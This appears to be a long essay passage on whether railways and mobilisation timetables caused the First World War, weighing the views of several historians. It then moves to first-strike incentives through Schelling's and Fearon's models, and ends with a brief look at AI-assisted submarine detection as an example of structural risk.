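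Germany's mobilisation plan, unlike those of the other powers, required units of the standing army to attack Belgium and Luxembourg as soon as the order went out. A French or Russian army could mobilise and then wait at the frontier while diplomats talked. The German General Staff kept the Liège attack so secret that, according to Van Evera, Bethmann Hollweg did not know of it, and possibly the Kaiser did not either. The leaders who had to authorise mobilisation may not have understood how little time it would leave them to negotiate.

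Until April 1913 the General Staff also kept a plan to send the main force east. Moltke then dropped it because he was convinced that France would join any war between Germany and Russia. This left Germany with a single plan, which began with an attack in the west even if the quarrel was in the east.

The historian Terence Zuber has argued that the Schlieffen Plan was invented after the war and that Germany's strategy in 1914 was defensive. Mombauer rejects this, quoting, among other evidence, a memorandum of December 1912 in which Moltke told the chancellor that an offensive against France would require violating Belgian neutrality.

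### From 24 July to 31 July

On 28 June 1914 an assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia, which Russia supported, and sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July. The next day Russia's ministers agreed in principle to mobilise against only Austria-Hungary if necessary.

On 25 July Russia began its "Period Preparatory to War", a set of measures meant to make a later mobilisation faster. The telegrams went out between 4 p.m. that day and 3.26 the next morning. France began its own preparations the same day and extended them on the next two days. Both governments tried to hide their preparations.

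On 27 July Russia openly warned Austria-Hungary that it would mobilise if Austrian troops crossed the Serbian frontier. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and Russia announced a partial mobilisation for the next day, partly to make its warning credible. The foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, also feared that the Austrians might be mobilising secretly, as they had done in Galicia in 1912 without Russian intelligence noticing.

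By 29 July the Austrians were shelling Belgrade, and Germany warned Russia that it would respond to even a partial mobilisation by mobilising too. Russia's generals told the government that they had no plan for a partial mobilisation and that improvising one would wreck the general one. Ministers had thought of partial mobilisation as a moderate course, but according to the generals they could only mobilise fully or back down.

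Tsar Nicholas II and Kaiser Wilhelm II both said no to war during the crisis, but people around them then persuaded them otherwise (Hamilton and Herwig, *Decisions for War, 1914–1917*, 2004). The tsar gave way on 30 July, and the order for general mobilisation went out at 6 p.m.

Sazonov hoped to keep this secret as well. According to the historian Luigi Albertini, Sazonov had not realised that officials would post the call-up in public. Albertini also gives a third-hand account that the German ambassador astonished the foreign ministry the next morning by arriving with one of the red posters.

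Berlin had reliable confirmation of Russia's general mobilisation by 11.45 a.m. on 31 July and ordered preliminary mobilisation at 1 p.m. It then sent ultimatums to Russia and France. But Russia's general mobilisation may not have been decisive. Van Evera thinks Germany had apparently decided to attack when it learned of Russia's partial mobilisation. If he is right, a workable Russian plan for partial mobilisation would not have kept Germany out.

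### The Kaiser's request on 1 August

France and Germany both ordered general mobilisation on the afternoon of 1 August, and Germany declared war on Russia that evening. France had already pulled its troops back ten kilometres from the border to show that it did not intend to attack.

Then a report from London suggested that Britain might guarantee French neutrality. The Kaiser asked Moltke to send the whole army east against Russia, but Moltke refused. In Barbara Tuchman's account, which Van Evera quotes, he replied that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised", and that an army sent east would be a disorganised mob of armed men with no arrangements for supply.

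The Kaiser telegraphed King George V that for "technical reasons" he could not countermand the mobilisation, but that he would not attack France if Britain guaranteed French neutrality. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, reproduces the message. The exchange rested on a misunderstanding, and the attack in the west went ahead.

In 1925 Hermann von Staabs, a former head of the General Staff's railway department, disputed Moltke's answer in a book on deploying the army on two fronts. Tsouras writes in a HistoryNet article that Staabs was outraged at the insult to his department and showed how he could have moved a million men in four armies to the east in ten days.

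Staabs was not running the railways in August 1914, although this gives that impression. *Who's Who*, an online collection of First World War biographies, names Wilhelm Groener as head of the department from 1912 and responsible for deploying the army by rail. Staabs was commanding a division in East Prussia when the war began. He knew the railway system well, but he would not have had to carry out the Kaiser's order. He was also defending his old department with eleven years of hindsight.

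The claim is still plausible in one respect. The General Staff must once have believed that the railways could manage a large eastern deployment, because Germany kept a plan for one until April 1913. By August 1914 that plan was 16 months out of date, and the western timetable was about to start. Railway staff would have had to replace that timetable overnight, and other officers would have had to find food and ammunition for the arriving armies. Staabs's figure covers troop transport, while Moltke's reply was also about supply.

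Moltke had other reasons to refuse. He wrote on the same day that he had never had much faith in French neutrality, and if France had attacked while the army was in Poland, western Germany would have been almost undefended. Many observers think German officers exaggerated the technical difficulty. Germany could probably have sent its main force east in 1914 if it had kept the plan up to date, but could not have done so safely at a few hours' notice. If so, the decision of April 1913 limited the Kaiser's options at least as much as the railways did.

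German troops entered Luxembourg on 1 August. On 2 August Germany demanded free passage through Belgium, which refused. Germany declared war on France on 3 August and invaded Belgium on 4 August, and Britain then declared war on Germany. Liège's defences were not ready. It held out longer than the planners had hoped, but the Germans took it in time for their armies to pass.

### What leaders thought a delay would cost

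Leaders on both sides spoke as if a day or two could decide the war. Joseph Joffre, the chief of the French general staff, told the cabinet that once Germany had begun to prepare, France would lose ten to twelve miles of ground for every 24 hours it delayed calling up reservists. If the German army was ready first, the French would have to assemble further back and abandon the territory in front of them.

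Conrad feared that the Russians would catch his troops in Galicia while they were still deploying. Moltke told the Austrians on 30 July that every hour of delay made things worse. On 1 August Bethmann Hollweg said that if Germany fell behind Russia, East and West Prussia, and perhaps Posen and Silesia, would be at Russia's mercy. In Russia even the minister of agriculture, Alexander Krivoshein, warned that delay would lead to "certain catastrophe".

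Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, was sometimes calmer. He seemed to think that Germany could start mobilising two or three days after Russia and still finish first. Many of the alarming statements came from generals who wanted a decision from hesitant politicians, so they had reason to make delay sound disastrous. Van Evera, who collected these statements, thinks the fears were mostly mistaken, since defenders had a large advantage in 1914 and could have stopped an enemy with a short lead. But the statements are good evidence of what politicians heard when they had to decide.

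A head start in mobilisation helps only if the other side does not notice it at once. Sazonov believed that Germany could quietly call up many of its reservists by personal letter. During the crisis, Joffre became convinced that the Germans had been preparing in secret for at least a week, but French and Russian officials exaggerated the German preparations they detected.

Van Evera used the records of the crisis to estimate how long secrecy lasted. He found that governments picked up signs of most major secret measures in roughly 6 to 18 hours and decided how to respond within one or two days. He concluded that a side could gain at most about two to four days by mobilising first. The figure is probably double the response time because a government that moves first gains a day or two and also avoids falling a day or two behind.

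His timings for what Germany knew are as follows:

| Secret measure | Orders given | First reports in Berlin | Berlin certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian preparatory measures | 4 p.m. on 25 July to 3.26 a.m. on 26 July | Early on 26 July | 4 p.m. on 27 July |
| Russian general mobilisation | 6 p.m. on 30 July | Very late on 30 July | 11.45 a.m. on 31 July |
| French preparatory measures | From 25 July | Unclear | Probably about two days later |

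The estimate of 6 to 18 hours fits Russia's general mobilisation well, since no government can hide a call-up of millions of men. The smaller preparatory measures were easier to hide. Berlin heard rumours of Russia's within hours but needed up to two days to confirm them, and a government might not want to call up its own reservists based only on a rumour.

Joffre estimated that France would give up between 10 and 24 miles of ground if it responded to a German mobilisation one or two days late. France and Germany ordered general mobilisation on the same afternoon, about two days after Russia.

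## Whether the railways helped cause the war

The English historian A. J. P. Taylor made the boldest claim about the railways' role in causing the war. In a passage that the National Archives quotes, he called it "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables", and in 1969 he published a book titled *War by Timetable*. He reasoned that the great powers depended on millions of conscripts, that only trains could carry them, and that nobody could improvise a timetable on that scale. Once the trains had started, they had to run to the places the planners had chosen. A government that stopped them halfway would lose an opportunity that might not come again.

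Barbara Tuchman, an American writer of popular history, gave a similar account in *The Guns of August* (1962). In her version, the heads of state were appalled to see how close war was and tried to back away, "but the pull of military schedules dragged them forward".

Both accounts assume that leaders wanted to stop and that nobody could stop the plans. Scholars have attacked both assumptions, and many of their arguments appear in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a forum built around an essay by Marc Trachtenberg, with replies by Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker. Trachtenberg remarks that stories like Tuchman's were always attractive because they cleared the politicians of every country of blame. Schuker adds that American strategists of the 1950s and 1960s feared a nuclear war that nobody intended, and found a ready-made example in 1914. Because the idea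 of an unintended war appealed to people for these reasons, its popularity is poor evidence that it is true.

### Who could stop the trains

Schuker, drawing on an earlier study by Trachtenberg, argues that civilians kept the final decision in every capital. In early 1912 General Joffre wanted to be able to advance into Belgium as far as Namur to meet the German attack he expected there. The French premier, Raymond Poincaré, refused because this would alienate Britain. When the Russian chief of staff told the tsar in 1914 that it was impossible to stop the mobilisation, the tsar answered, "stop it all the same". Schuker argues that the tsar gave way later only because his foreign minister, Sazonov, persuaded him that Germany had in effect already chosen war.

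The Kaiser could interrupt even Germany's mobilisation, the most tightly timed in Europe, at least briefly. Moltke refused to turn the army round and send it east, but when the Kaiser also told him to hold up the advance in the west, he had to comply until the hopeful report from London proved mistaken.

The winter of 1912–13 also poses a problem for Taylor's argument. During the First Balkan War, Austria-Hungary and Russia sent troops by train to their common border and kept them mobilised there from December to March, and the crisis ended peacefully. However, Germany had not mobilised, so the episode does not show what would have happened if the German timetable had also been in effect.

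The best defence of Taylor is that generals can influence a decision without overruling anyone. Russia's ministers had no workable partial mobilisation to choose in July 1914, and the Kaiser had no eastern plan. In both cases political leaders made the decision, but earlier timetable planning had limited their options. This claim is much weaker than Taylor's, and it puts much of the blame on the planners, who could have prepared other timetables for the same tracks.

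### Mobilisation and the negotiations

Trachtenberg accepts a more careful version of the argument, in which Russia's general mobilisation cut short negotiations that might have succeeded. Until 29 July, German leaders thought Russia was bluffing and encouraged Austria-Hungary to punish Serbia in a local war. Then the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, learned of Russia's partial mobilisation. At three o'clock the next morning, he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated settlement.

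On 29 July Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, warned Germany that Britain would probably join a continental war, but said that he could obtain satisfaction for Austria-Hungary if the powers accepted mediation. By 31 July he was willing to keep Britain out of the war if Germany made a reasonable proposal and France and Russia rejected it. Russia had already ordered general mobilisation, and the historian Luigi Albertini thought that the news had probably reached Berlin before anyone in London had drafted the telegram containing Grey's offer.

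Trachtenberg calls the argument "largely correct" but adds that the negotiations had started only because war had become a real danger. Russia's military measures convinced Bethmann that the Russians were serious. Without them, Germany might have kept supporting a local war, and the talks might not have gone ahead. The military preparations brought the governments to negotiate but also left them very little time to do it.

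It is also unclear how close they were to agreement. Sazonov said on 27 July that there must be a way to teach Serbia a lesson while respecting its sovereignty, but historians do not know what he would have offered. Trachtenberg finds it astonishing how little thought any government gave to the terms of a settlement.

The Russians also knew of the danger. They tried to hide the preparations they agreed to on 24 and 25 July, which they would probably not have done if they had thought them harmless. A Russian document of November 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy while the army got ready. On 30 July France advised Russia to say it was slowing its preparations for the sake of peace, but to continue them.

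This evidence weakens Tuchman's picture of helpless statesmen more than it weakens the structural argument, which requires only that the situation rewarded risky choices. People can respond to a reward with full knowledge of the risk. Russia's railways were slow, so its ministers had reason to start preparing early and in secret. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia was ready, so Moltke had reason to worry about every Russian step. In a memorandum of 28 July he warned that Germany's military position was worsening daily. Ulrich Trumpener's 1976 research showed that German officers knew a good deal about the Russian preparations by 28 July, which makes their impatience easier to understand.

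### Whether Germany wanted a continental war

If German leaders wanted a continental war anyway, the railways and the secrecy explain much less. In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany bore the main responsibility for the war, and historians have argued about it ever since. Copeland defends part of Fischer's case by asking how each government would have ranked the possible outcomes of the crisis. He thinks that Trachtenberg has Germany's ranking wrong:

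| Germany's preference | Trachtenberg's view, as Copeland describes it | Copeland's view |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Local war in the Balkans | Continental war with Austria-Hungary's support |
| Second | Negotiated peace | Local war in the Balkans |
| Third | Peace on existing terms | Negotiated peace |
| Fourth | Continental war with Austria-Hungary's support | Peace on existing terms |
| Worst | Continental war without allies | Continental war without allies |

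The order of Germany's preferences matters a great deal for the railway example. In the middle column, Germany gets a war that it likes less than peace, so something about the crisis has to explain the outcome. In the right-hand column, it gets what it wanted most, so the war can be explained without any pressure from timetables.

Copeland's case rests on two puzzles: why Germany restrained Austria-Hungary in 1912–13, and why it urged Austria-Hungary on in July 1914. In February 1913 Bethmann wrote to the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister that it would be an enormous error to force a solution when there was a prospect of settling the conflict later on much better terms. Copeland thinks Germany was waiting to finish its military build-up and the Kiel Canal.

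The second puzzle is why Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, weeks before it expected major fighting there. Copeland argues that Berlin feared Russia and Austria-Hungary might still make peace. On 31 July, a German official reportedly admitted that the government's only fear was that Russia would back down. The next day, when it seemed France might stay out of the war, Moltke said that all Germany needed now was for Russia to back off too.

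The two remarks are suggestive but not decisive. The British ambassador in Russia learned of the first through a neutral diplomat and published it in 1923. Moltke may simply have made the second in exasperation as he watched the Kaiser take his war plan apart. Bethmann's telegram of 30 July is also hard to fit into Copeland's ranking, unless he sent it mainly to make Russia look like the aggressor.

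Schuker largely agrees with Copeland but does not go quite as far. Both quote the diary entry for 8 July by Kurt Riezler, Bethmann's secretary, which records Bethmann saying that if war did not come, Germany would still have a chance of splitting France and Russia. Copeland infers from the word "still" that this was Bethmann's second choice, after war. Schuker prefers to say that Bethmann deliberately risked war to split France and Russia, and did not shrink from war when it came. On that reading, intention still matters most, but the crisis also helps explain the war.

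The political scientist Keir Lieber attacked the idea of an unintended war more directly. In *The New History of World War I* (2007), he argued that German leaders provoked the war "with eyes wide open" to dominate the continent. In his view, they knew it would probably be long and bloody, and fear that their enemies would move first was not why they attacked. If he is right, the case gives little support to theories about security dilemmas, which scholars had largely built on it.

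Another political scientist, Jack Snyder, answered Lieber in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (Snyder and Lieber, 2008). According to SIWPS's *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I*, a notice from a research institute at Columbia University, Snyder offered his own explanation in 2014. He argued that every great power saw 1914 as a favourable year for war because of worries about its allies and conditions at home. German ambition alone could not have made them all see it that way. Russia's preparations and Moltke's memorandum also count against Lieber, since they suggest that fear of falling behind did influence people during the last week. They do not refute him, though, because Moltke could have wanted a war and also been afraid of starting it late.

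Williamson (2014), however, found in *July 1914 revisited and revised* that recent work had weakened the case for full German responsibility. Serbia now looks more culpable, the Franco-Russian alliance more aggressive, and Russian policy more assertive, though Germany remains central to any explanation. It is fair to conclude that Germany was more willing than the other large powers to accept a continental war, but historians still dispute whether its leaders preferred such a war to peace from the start.

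### Railways and the belief in attack

Van Evera attributes much of the danger to the "cult of the offensive", the mistaken belief that attackers had the advantage in modern war. He lists railways, barbed wire, the machine gun and better rifles among the inventions that had in fact strengthened defenders.

Although railways were useful to Germany's plan of attack, an invading army moves away from its own stations and has to rely on lines that the enemy has had time to wreck, while a retreating army falls back towards its own. Belgian railway workers sabotaged their network in 1914 to slow the Germans down. Russia's tracks had a different gauge, so German trains could not simply continue across the border. According to Schuker, the roads and railways of Belgium and northern France had room for 22 army corps on the German right wing, but a breakthrough required 33.

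On the other hand, railways could help an attacker before both armies had assembled. In 1870 Prussia and its allies brought 462,000 soldiers to the French frontier, where France had only 270,000, and the war went badly for France from then on. Generals who remembered 1870 had some reason to think that speed won wars, but they wrongly assumed that a good start would still bring a quick victory against machine guns and trenches.

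Some of their arguments were bad. Ferdinand Foch, a French general, tried to prove mathematically that better guns favour the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference rises to 10,000. But the attackers fire twice as many bullets as the defenders in both cases. Foch also ignored that defenders can shoot from a trench while attackers have to cross open ground.

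Van Evera's account of the reward for mobilising first helps separate the effect of the trains from that of the belief. The reward depends on how secretly a side can mobilise, how much mobilising first shifts the balance of forces, and how much territory the new balance would let that side take or hold. If any of these is zero, there is no reward.

Railways greatly increased how far a head start could shift the balance of forces. At the rates van Creveld gives, a two-day lead was worth 24 trains on a double-track line in 1870 and 120 in 1914. But those extra trains mattered only if the soldiers in them could take or hold ground that they would otherwise have lost, and generals expected this mainly because they believed in attack. If they had understood how strong the defence was, they could have let the other side start two days earlier.

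The danger might therefore have been reduced without changing the railways. If staff officers had drawn the right lessons from the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War, in which entrenched troops had proved hard to dislodge, the same railways would have caused less alarm.

This theory faces two serious objections. Schuker argues that in Britain and France the cult of the offensive affected military strategy but never policy, and that Russia had no motive to strike first because it knew its army was too weak. The second objection follows from Lieber's claim that the Germans did not misjudge modern war. Copeland also accepts that the German military did not expect a short war and was not very confident of winning. Van Evera, however, quotes Bethmann predicting a "brief storm".

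These views can be reconciled. A general may expect a long war and still think that the first two weeks will decide whether he fights it on his own soil or the enemy's. Joffre made this kind of argument when he warned how much ground France would lose for each day of delay. Schuker's objection is stronger for France and Britain than for Germany, where military strategy left politicians so little time that the strategy more or less became policy.

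A mistaken belief can also be part of a structure. If one sceptical general had replaced Moltke in 1914, his colleagues, allies and enemies would still have believed in the attack and acted on that belief. The error would have had much the same effect as a physical fact about the railways, except that people could have corrected it more easily.

### Two different effects

Discussions of "war by timetable" often merge two effects of the railways. During the crisis, existing lines created pressure to mobilise first, which acted over hours or days. Germany also feared the lines that Russia was going to build in Poland, and this gave some Germans a motive for preventive war, because a war in 1914 looked better to them than a war in 1917.

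The two effects matter at different points in the crisis. Germany promised Austria-Hungary its support on 5 and 6 July, more than two weeks before Russia began to prepare. Fear of the future can explain that promise, but pressure to mobilise first cannot. That pressure better explains the last week of July, when Russian ministers were secretly trying to gain a few days and German generals were demanding a response.

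Once the crisis had begun, everyone felt some pressure to keep up, but the Polish railways gave Germany a reason to hurry and France and Russia a reason to wait. Copeland uses this to argue that neither France nor Russia wanted a general war in 1914, since both would have been stronger three years later. Trachtenberg had pointed to remarks by French officers who thought they would never find a better occasion for war. Copeland replies that most such remarks date from late July, when the French already thought war was coming and cared mainly about having Russia beside them.

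Copeland rejects the claim that mobilisation schedules forced anyone into war, but his own explanation depends on the second effect. Bethmann's remark about Russia's railways in Poland comes from the diary that Copeland relies on, and the same entry calls Russia an ever heavier nightmare for Germany. So although Copeland is a determined critic of Taylor, his account still includes the railways as something German leaders feared.

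How much the railways contributed to the war is harder to judge. Copeland stresses that Russia had three times Germany's population and forty times its land. Jagow listed Russia's army and Baltic fleet as well as its railways. Even without the planned Polish lines, German leaders would have had plenty to worry about. But a large population threatens a neighbour much less if its soldiers take months to arrive, and the railways were the part of Russia's growth that would bring them sooner.

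Scholars also disagree about whether the fear was reasonable. Schuker calls it a "paranoid fantasy". Jagow admitted that the Russian government of the day was peace-loving. Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, told him that Russia had no motive to attack, and two prominent businessmen, Max Warburg and Albert Ballin, tried to persuade the Kaiser that Germany was growing stronger every year and could safely wait. But Robert Jervis, who introduced the forum, does not find Germany's fears unreasonable, though he accepts that its leaders might have found better policies for dealing with them.

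David Stevenson turned Taylor's phrase into a question in the title of his study of the railway race, *War by timetable?* (Stevenson, 1999). His wider work on armaments supports a middle position. 1914-1918-online's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy* groups him with historians who find that land armaments helped to cause the war, after earlier crises had already raised tensions. He also thought that governments would probably have spent much more on railways and fortifications if the arms race had continued after 1914. Much of what Germany feared had therefore been planned but not built. Mitchell, who studied the French and German networks, similarly concluded that even if the railways did not lead directly to war, they clearly sped up the competition between the powers.

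### The example and the definition of structural risk

The counterfactual test is to estimate how much of the danger would have remained if one actor had behaved differently. The obvious change to consider is a different German war plan.

If the General Staff had planned to hold both frontiers and wait, Germany could have answered Russia's mobilisation with its own and kept talking, as Austria-Hungary and Russia had done in the winter of 1912–13. Germany would not have needed to seize Liège in the first days or march through Belgium, and Britain might have stayed out, at least for a time. This change in one country's plan would have removed most of the danger that came from haste. It would probably also have limited the war's spread, since the actual plan turned a quarrel about Serbia into an invasion of Belgium and France.

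A different plan would not have removed the fear of Russia's growth, so if Copeland is right, a German government with a slower plan would still have looked for a chance to fight. The decisive change would then be a different German decision in early July, again a change in a single actor. Either way, the outbreak of war in 1914 does poorly on this version of the test.

A different Russian decision on 24 or 30 July might also have prevented or at least postponed the war, so the test is hard to apply here, as it usually is when there are few actors.

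A more informative question is whether another competent and well-meaning government in Germany's position would have done the same. That position explains why German leaders were afraid much better than it explains what they did. Any German government would have faced a hostile alliance on two sides, and almost any would have noticed the railways in Poland. But Lichnowsky, Warburg and Ballin looked at the same situation and recommended patience. The General Staff had also kept an eastern plan until 1913, so Germany's geography did not force it to rely on a single plan.

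When Jervis teaches the prisoner's dilemma, a collective action problem with two players, a student occasionally asks who put the people in this situation. The question complicates any division between actors and their situation. In 1914 the governments had largely created the situation themselves, as each had helped over the previous decade to create the incentives the others faced. Germany's plan made a Russian mobilisation dangerous, and Russia's reforms and railway programme made the Germans feel that time was running out.

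Zwetsloot and Dafoe chose the railways partly on the grounds that nobody had deliberately misused them, which is also doubtful. Some of the lines had a military purpose from the start. French and Belgian observers noticed the Germans building sidings with very long platforms in quiet villages near the border, where no ordinary traffic could have needed them. In August 1914 German troops used the railways to invade a neutral country. If misuse means using a technology to do harm, this looks like misuse, particularly if the leaders who ordered the invasion wanted a continental war.

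A military railway does what it is for when it delivers an army, so "working as intended" is a weak reassurance when the intention is to fight. The idea of a technology causing wide harm while working as intended fits other cases better. France needed its lines to get its own army to the frontier in time, whatever Germany intended. Russia's reform of 1910 alarmed Berlin and Vienna even though the war plan behind it was defensive.

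Taylor's claim that the timetables imposed the war fails, because politicians could and did interrupt mobilisation and at least one government was willing to fight. But the evidence does support the claim that the railways were a contributing cause. They made possible a German plan that left diplomats only days to work in, and they added to Germany's fear of waiting. The evidence for the fear is stronger, since German leaders wrote it down before the armies moved and Copeland accepts it. Historians may never settle how much either factor contributed.

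Zwetsloot and Dafoe needed only an example of what a technology could do, and the unbuilt Polish railways are a better one than the timetables.

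## Technologies that reward striking first

In the last week of July 1914, the generals expected a first-move advantage, a gain from mobilising or attacking before the opponent. Political scientists call a war pre-emptive when a government starts it to win this advantage or deny it to the other side. A pre-emptive attacker expects the enemy to strike within days or hours, unlike a government that starts a preventive war.

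### Schelling on mutual alarm

The American economist Thomas Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) how a pre-emptive war could begin between two governments that would both prefer peace. If each government knows that whoever attacks first will probably win, and knows that the other knows it too, each has to fear an attack that the other would launch only out of fear. A precaution or a false alarm can set off this fear, and every sign of nervousness on one side gives the other more reason to attack immediately. In an extreme case Schelling imagined, where weapons arrive almost without warning and do decisive damage, the outcome would depend simply on which side first found the suspense unbearable. The blog post *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it...* (Isegoria, 2026) reprints long extracts from the book.

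He also asked how things would have gone in 1914 if a hundred miles of rough water had separated every power from its most worrying enemy. An invader would have had to put its army on troopships, which the defender's submarines could attack, then land on defended beaches and rely on calm weather for supplies. The defender would have had good communications on land and could have used guns mounted on trains. Schelling thought that even an aggressor would then have had to goad its opponent into starting the war. The technology is the same in this scenario as in the real 1914, so the railways did not reward attack by themselves, but in combination with land borders and armies of reservists.

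Schelling compared rail mobilisation with the American bombers of his day. Bombers on an airfield are easy to destroy, so they take off on warning of an attack. They then have to fly towards their targets, because circling would waste fuel they need if the war is real. If commanders call them back, they land short of fuel, with tired crews, and no longer coordinated with one another. For a while they are more vulnerable and less ready than if they had never left. A president who ordered take-off as a precaution might therefore soon have to choose between attacking and accepting a period of weakness.

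Early missiles could have created the same problem, because crews would have needed fifteen minutes to an hour to fuel them and could not have kept them fuelled indefinitely. Solid fuel solved this before it became serious. Israel has a version of the problem that engineers cannot solve, because its army consists mostly of reservists. Full mobilisation takes most of the able-bodied workforce away from their jobs, so the country cannot stay mobilised for long, and its leaders have to decide quickly whether to strike or negotiate.

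Schelling thought that instability could sometimes make people safer by making them more careful. He wrote that a canoe can be safer than a rowboat if it makes quarrelsome passengers sit still. If small wars could never grow into large ones, governments would have less reason to avoid small wars. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union apparently avoided any drastic alert, possibly so as not to make things worse. But this kind of caution requires leaders to know that their situation is unstable. Schelling quoted the historian Michael Howard on how little the national leaders of 1914 understood about the mobilisation systems they relied on.

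### Fearon's condition

The political scientist James Fearon gave the argument a mathematical form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which starts from a puzzle. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so two governments that can foresee its likely result should both do better by agreeing on a similar result without fighting. An explanation of war between rational governments therefore has to show what stops them from making such a deal.

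First-move advantages may be one reason two sides fight even when both would rather have peace. Fearon imagined two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often sustain such promises by punishing whoever breaks one, but a gunslinger killed by a shot in the back can't retaliate.

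Suppose that states A and B dispute something worth 1, and that the winner of a war takes all of it. A peaceful settlement gives a share x to A and the rest, 1 − x, to B. Let p_f be A's chance of winning if A strikes first, and p_s be A's chance if B strikes first. The costs of war to A and B are c_A and c_B, in the same units as the prize.

- If A strikes first, it can expect p_f − c_A. It will keep the peace only if x is at least that much.
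- If B strikes first, B wins with probability 1 − p_s and can expect 1 − p_s − c_B. It will keep the peace only if 1 − x is at least that much, which means that x can be at most p_s + c_B.

A settlement that satisfies both has to lie between p_f − c_A and p_s + c_B. There is no such settlement if the first number is larger than the second, which happens when

p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B.

In words, peace becomes unenforceable when moving first improves a side's chances by more than the war would cost both sides together.

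The table shows two cases, and in both, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.15. The lower rows assume that the states split the prize equally in peace and that each has an even chance of winning if both attack at once.

| | Chances of 0.6 and 0.4 | Chances of 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Least that A will accept | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Most that B will let A have | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Each side's result if both keep the peace | 0.50 | 0.50 |
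| Result for a side that attacks alone | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Result for a side that waits and is attacked | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Result for each if both attack at once | 0.35 | 0.35 |

In the first case, any settlement that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55 of the prize will hold. In the second, no settlement will hold, because each side wants at least 0.55 and the two shares can add up to only 1. This happens even though both governments know the odds and the costs exactly, neither enjoys war, and both would much rather have half the prize than fight over it. Each still does better by attacking, whatever it expects the other to do.

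The second case also passes both versions of the counterfactual test, although there are only two actors. If A resolved never to attack, B would still gain by attacking A, and any other competent government in B's place would have the same incentive. In the first case, by contrast, B has no reason to attack a neighbour that will certainly wait. The size of the first-move advantage therefore matters more to the test than the small number of actors.

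### Smaller advantages and fear

Even in the first case, peace depends on what each side expects. A does best to wait if it is sure that B will wait, but if it is sure that B will attack, it does better to attack too and get 0.35 instead of 0.25. With these numbers, attacking becomes the better choice once A puts the chance of an attack by B above one in three. If the chances of winning were 0.64 and 0.36, that threshold would fall to about 7%. If moving first brought no advantage, attacking would never be the better choice, however likely A thought an attack by B was.

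This is close to what Schelling called the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Fearon doubts that it often matters on its own. He argues that if two governments each prefer to wait as long as the other does, they should be able to say so and settle the matter, and he cites Robert Powell's finding that no such spiral can develop between rational adversaries. Talking may help less than this suggests. In the first case, a government that has decided to attack gains 0.10 if its victim believes its assurances and waits, so it has reason to give the same assurances as a government that intends to wait. On 30 July 1914, for example, France advised Russia to give dishonest assurances.

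Fearon did not think 1914 fully met his condition. The same governments had been at peace for years with the same railways. Worries about who would strike first arose late in the crisis, and governments had to weigh them against the political damage of looking like the aggressor. Fearon thought first-move advantages mostly make other causes of war more dangerous by leaving less room for a settlement. In the example, the range of workable settlements would be 0.30 wide without any advantage but is only 0.10 wide with chances of 0.6 and 0.4, so an otherwise harmless bluff or misjudgement can push the two sides out of it.

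He also distinguished between kinds of offensive advantage. In a more formal version of Schelling's canoe example, he argued that a new weapon that only makes total victory and total defeat more likely, and draws less likely, may make governments that care most about survival more careful.

### Weapons that survive an attack

In the late 1950s the United States kept its bombers on a small number of airfields. In 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested a long-range missile, and American planners worried that a surprise attack could destroy the bombers on the ground. Having more bombers than the enemy gave little protection if, in Schelling's illustration, one aircraft could destroy 45 of them on an airfield. The United States put its bombers on higher alert and replaced its large Atlas missiles with smaller ones, the Minuteman in scattered and hardened silos and the Polaris in submarines.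 An Atlas could do as much damage as several Minutemen, but it was less likely to survive a surprise attack.

Fearon's condition helps explain why this worked. The difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so if the costs of war add up to more than 1, there is always room for a settlement, however much a surprise attack improves the odds. Second-strike capability keeps the costs that high. Suppose a successful strike would win A the whole prize instead of half, but one surviving submarine could do damage that A's leaders count as 50 times the value of the prize. The strike is then worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 1%.

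A country can avoid losing its missiles in a surprise attack by launching them as soon as its radar gives warning, or by building missiles that can survive the attack. Schelling noted that the two methods compete for money and have very different effects in a crisis. A government that relies on warning may have fifteen minutes to decide whether an ambiguous signal is real, and could start a war by mistake. A government whose missiles can survive an attack has time to check. Its opponent knows this and can be less nervous too, so both can follow the rule "When in doubt, wait."

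The 1% in the example applies to a government that expects peace if it does nothing. In a severe crisis, leaders may think that war is coming anyway, and compare striking first with being struck. If a first strike would halve the destruction of their own country, and they care only about limiting that destruction, striking is the better choice once they put the chance of an enemy attack above 50%. If better tracking of enemy missiles let them prevent nine-tenths of the destruction, the threshold would fall to 10%. A moderate improvement in tracking would therefore not lead a government to strike first in peacetime, but it might in a crisis.

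### Finding submarines

Zwetsloot and Dafoe feared that AI would make such improvements possible. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper on artificial general intelligence, adds that nuclear powers worried about their forces would move towards hair-trigger alert and have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously.

Submarines are the hardest of these forces to find. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described how AI might help in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Software could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, such as sonar, magnetic instruments that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that picks up wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow whatever the sensors found. Both doubt that this will work well enough. A single submarine can carry as many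 as 200 warheads, so an attacker who missed one would have gained very little.

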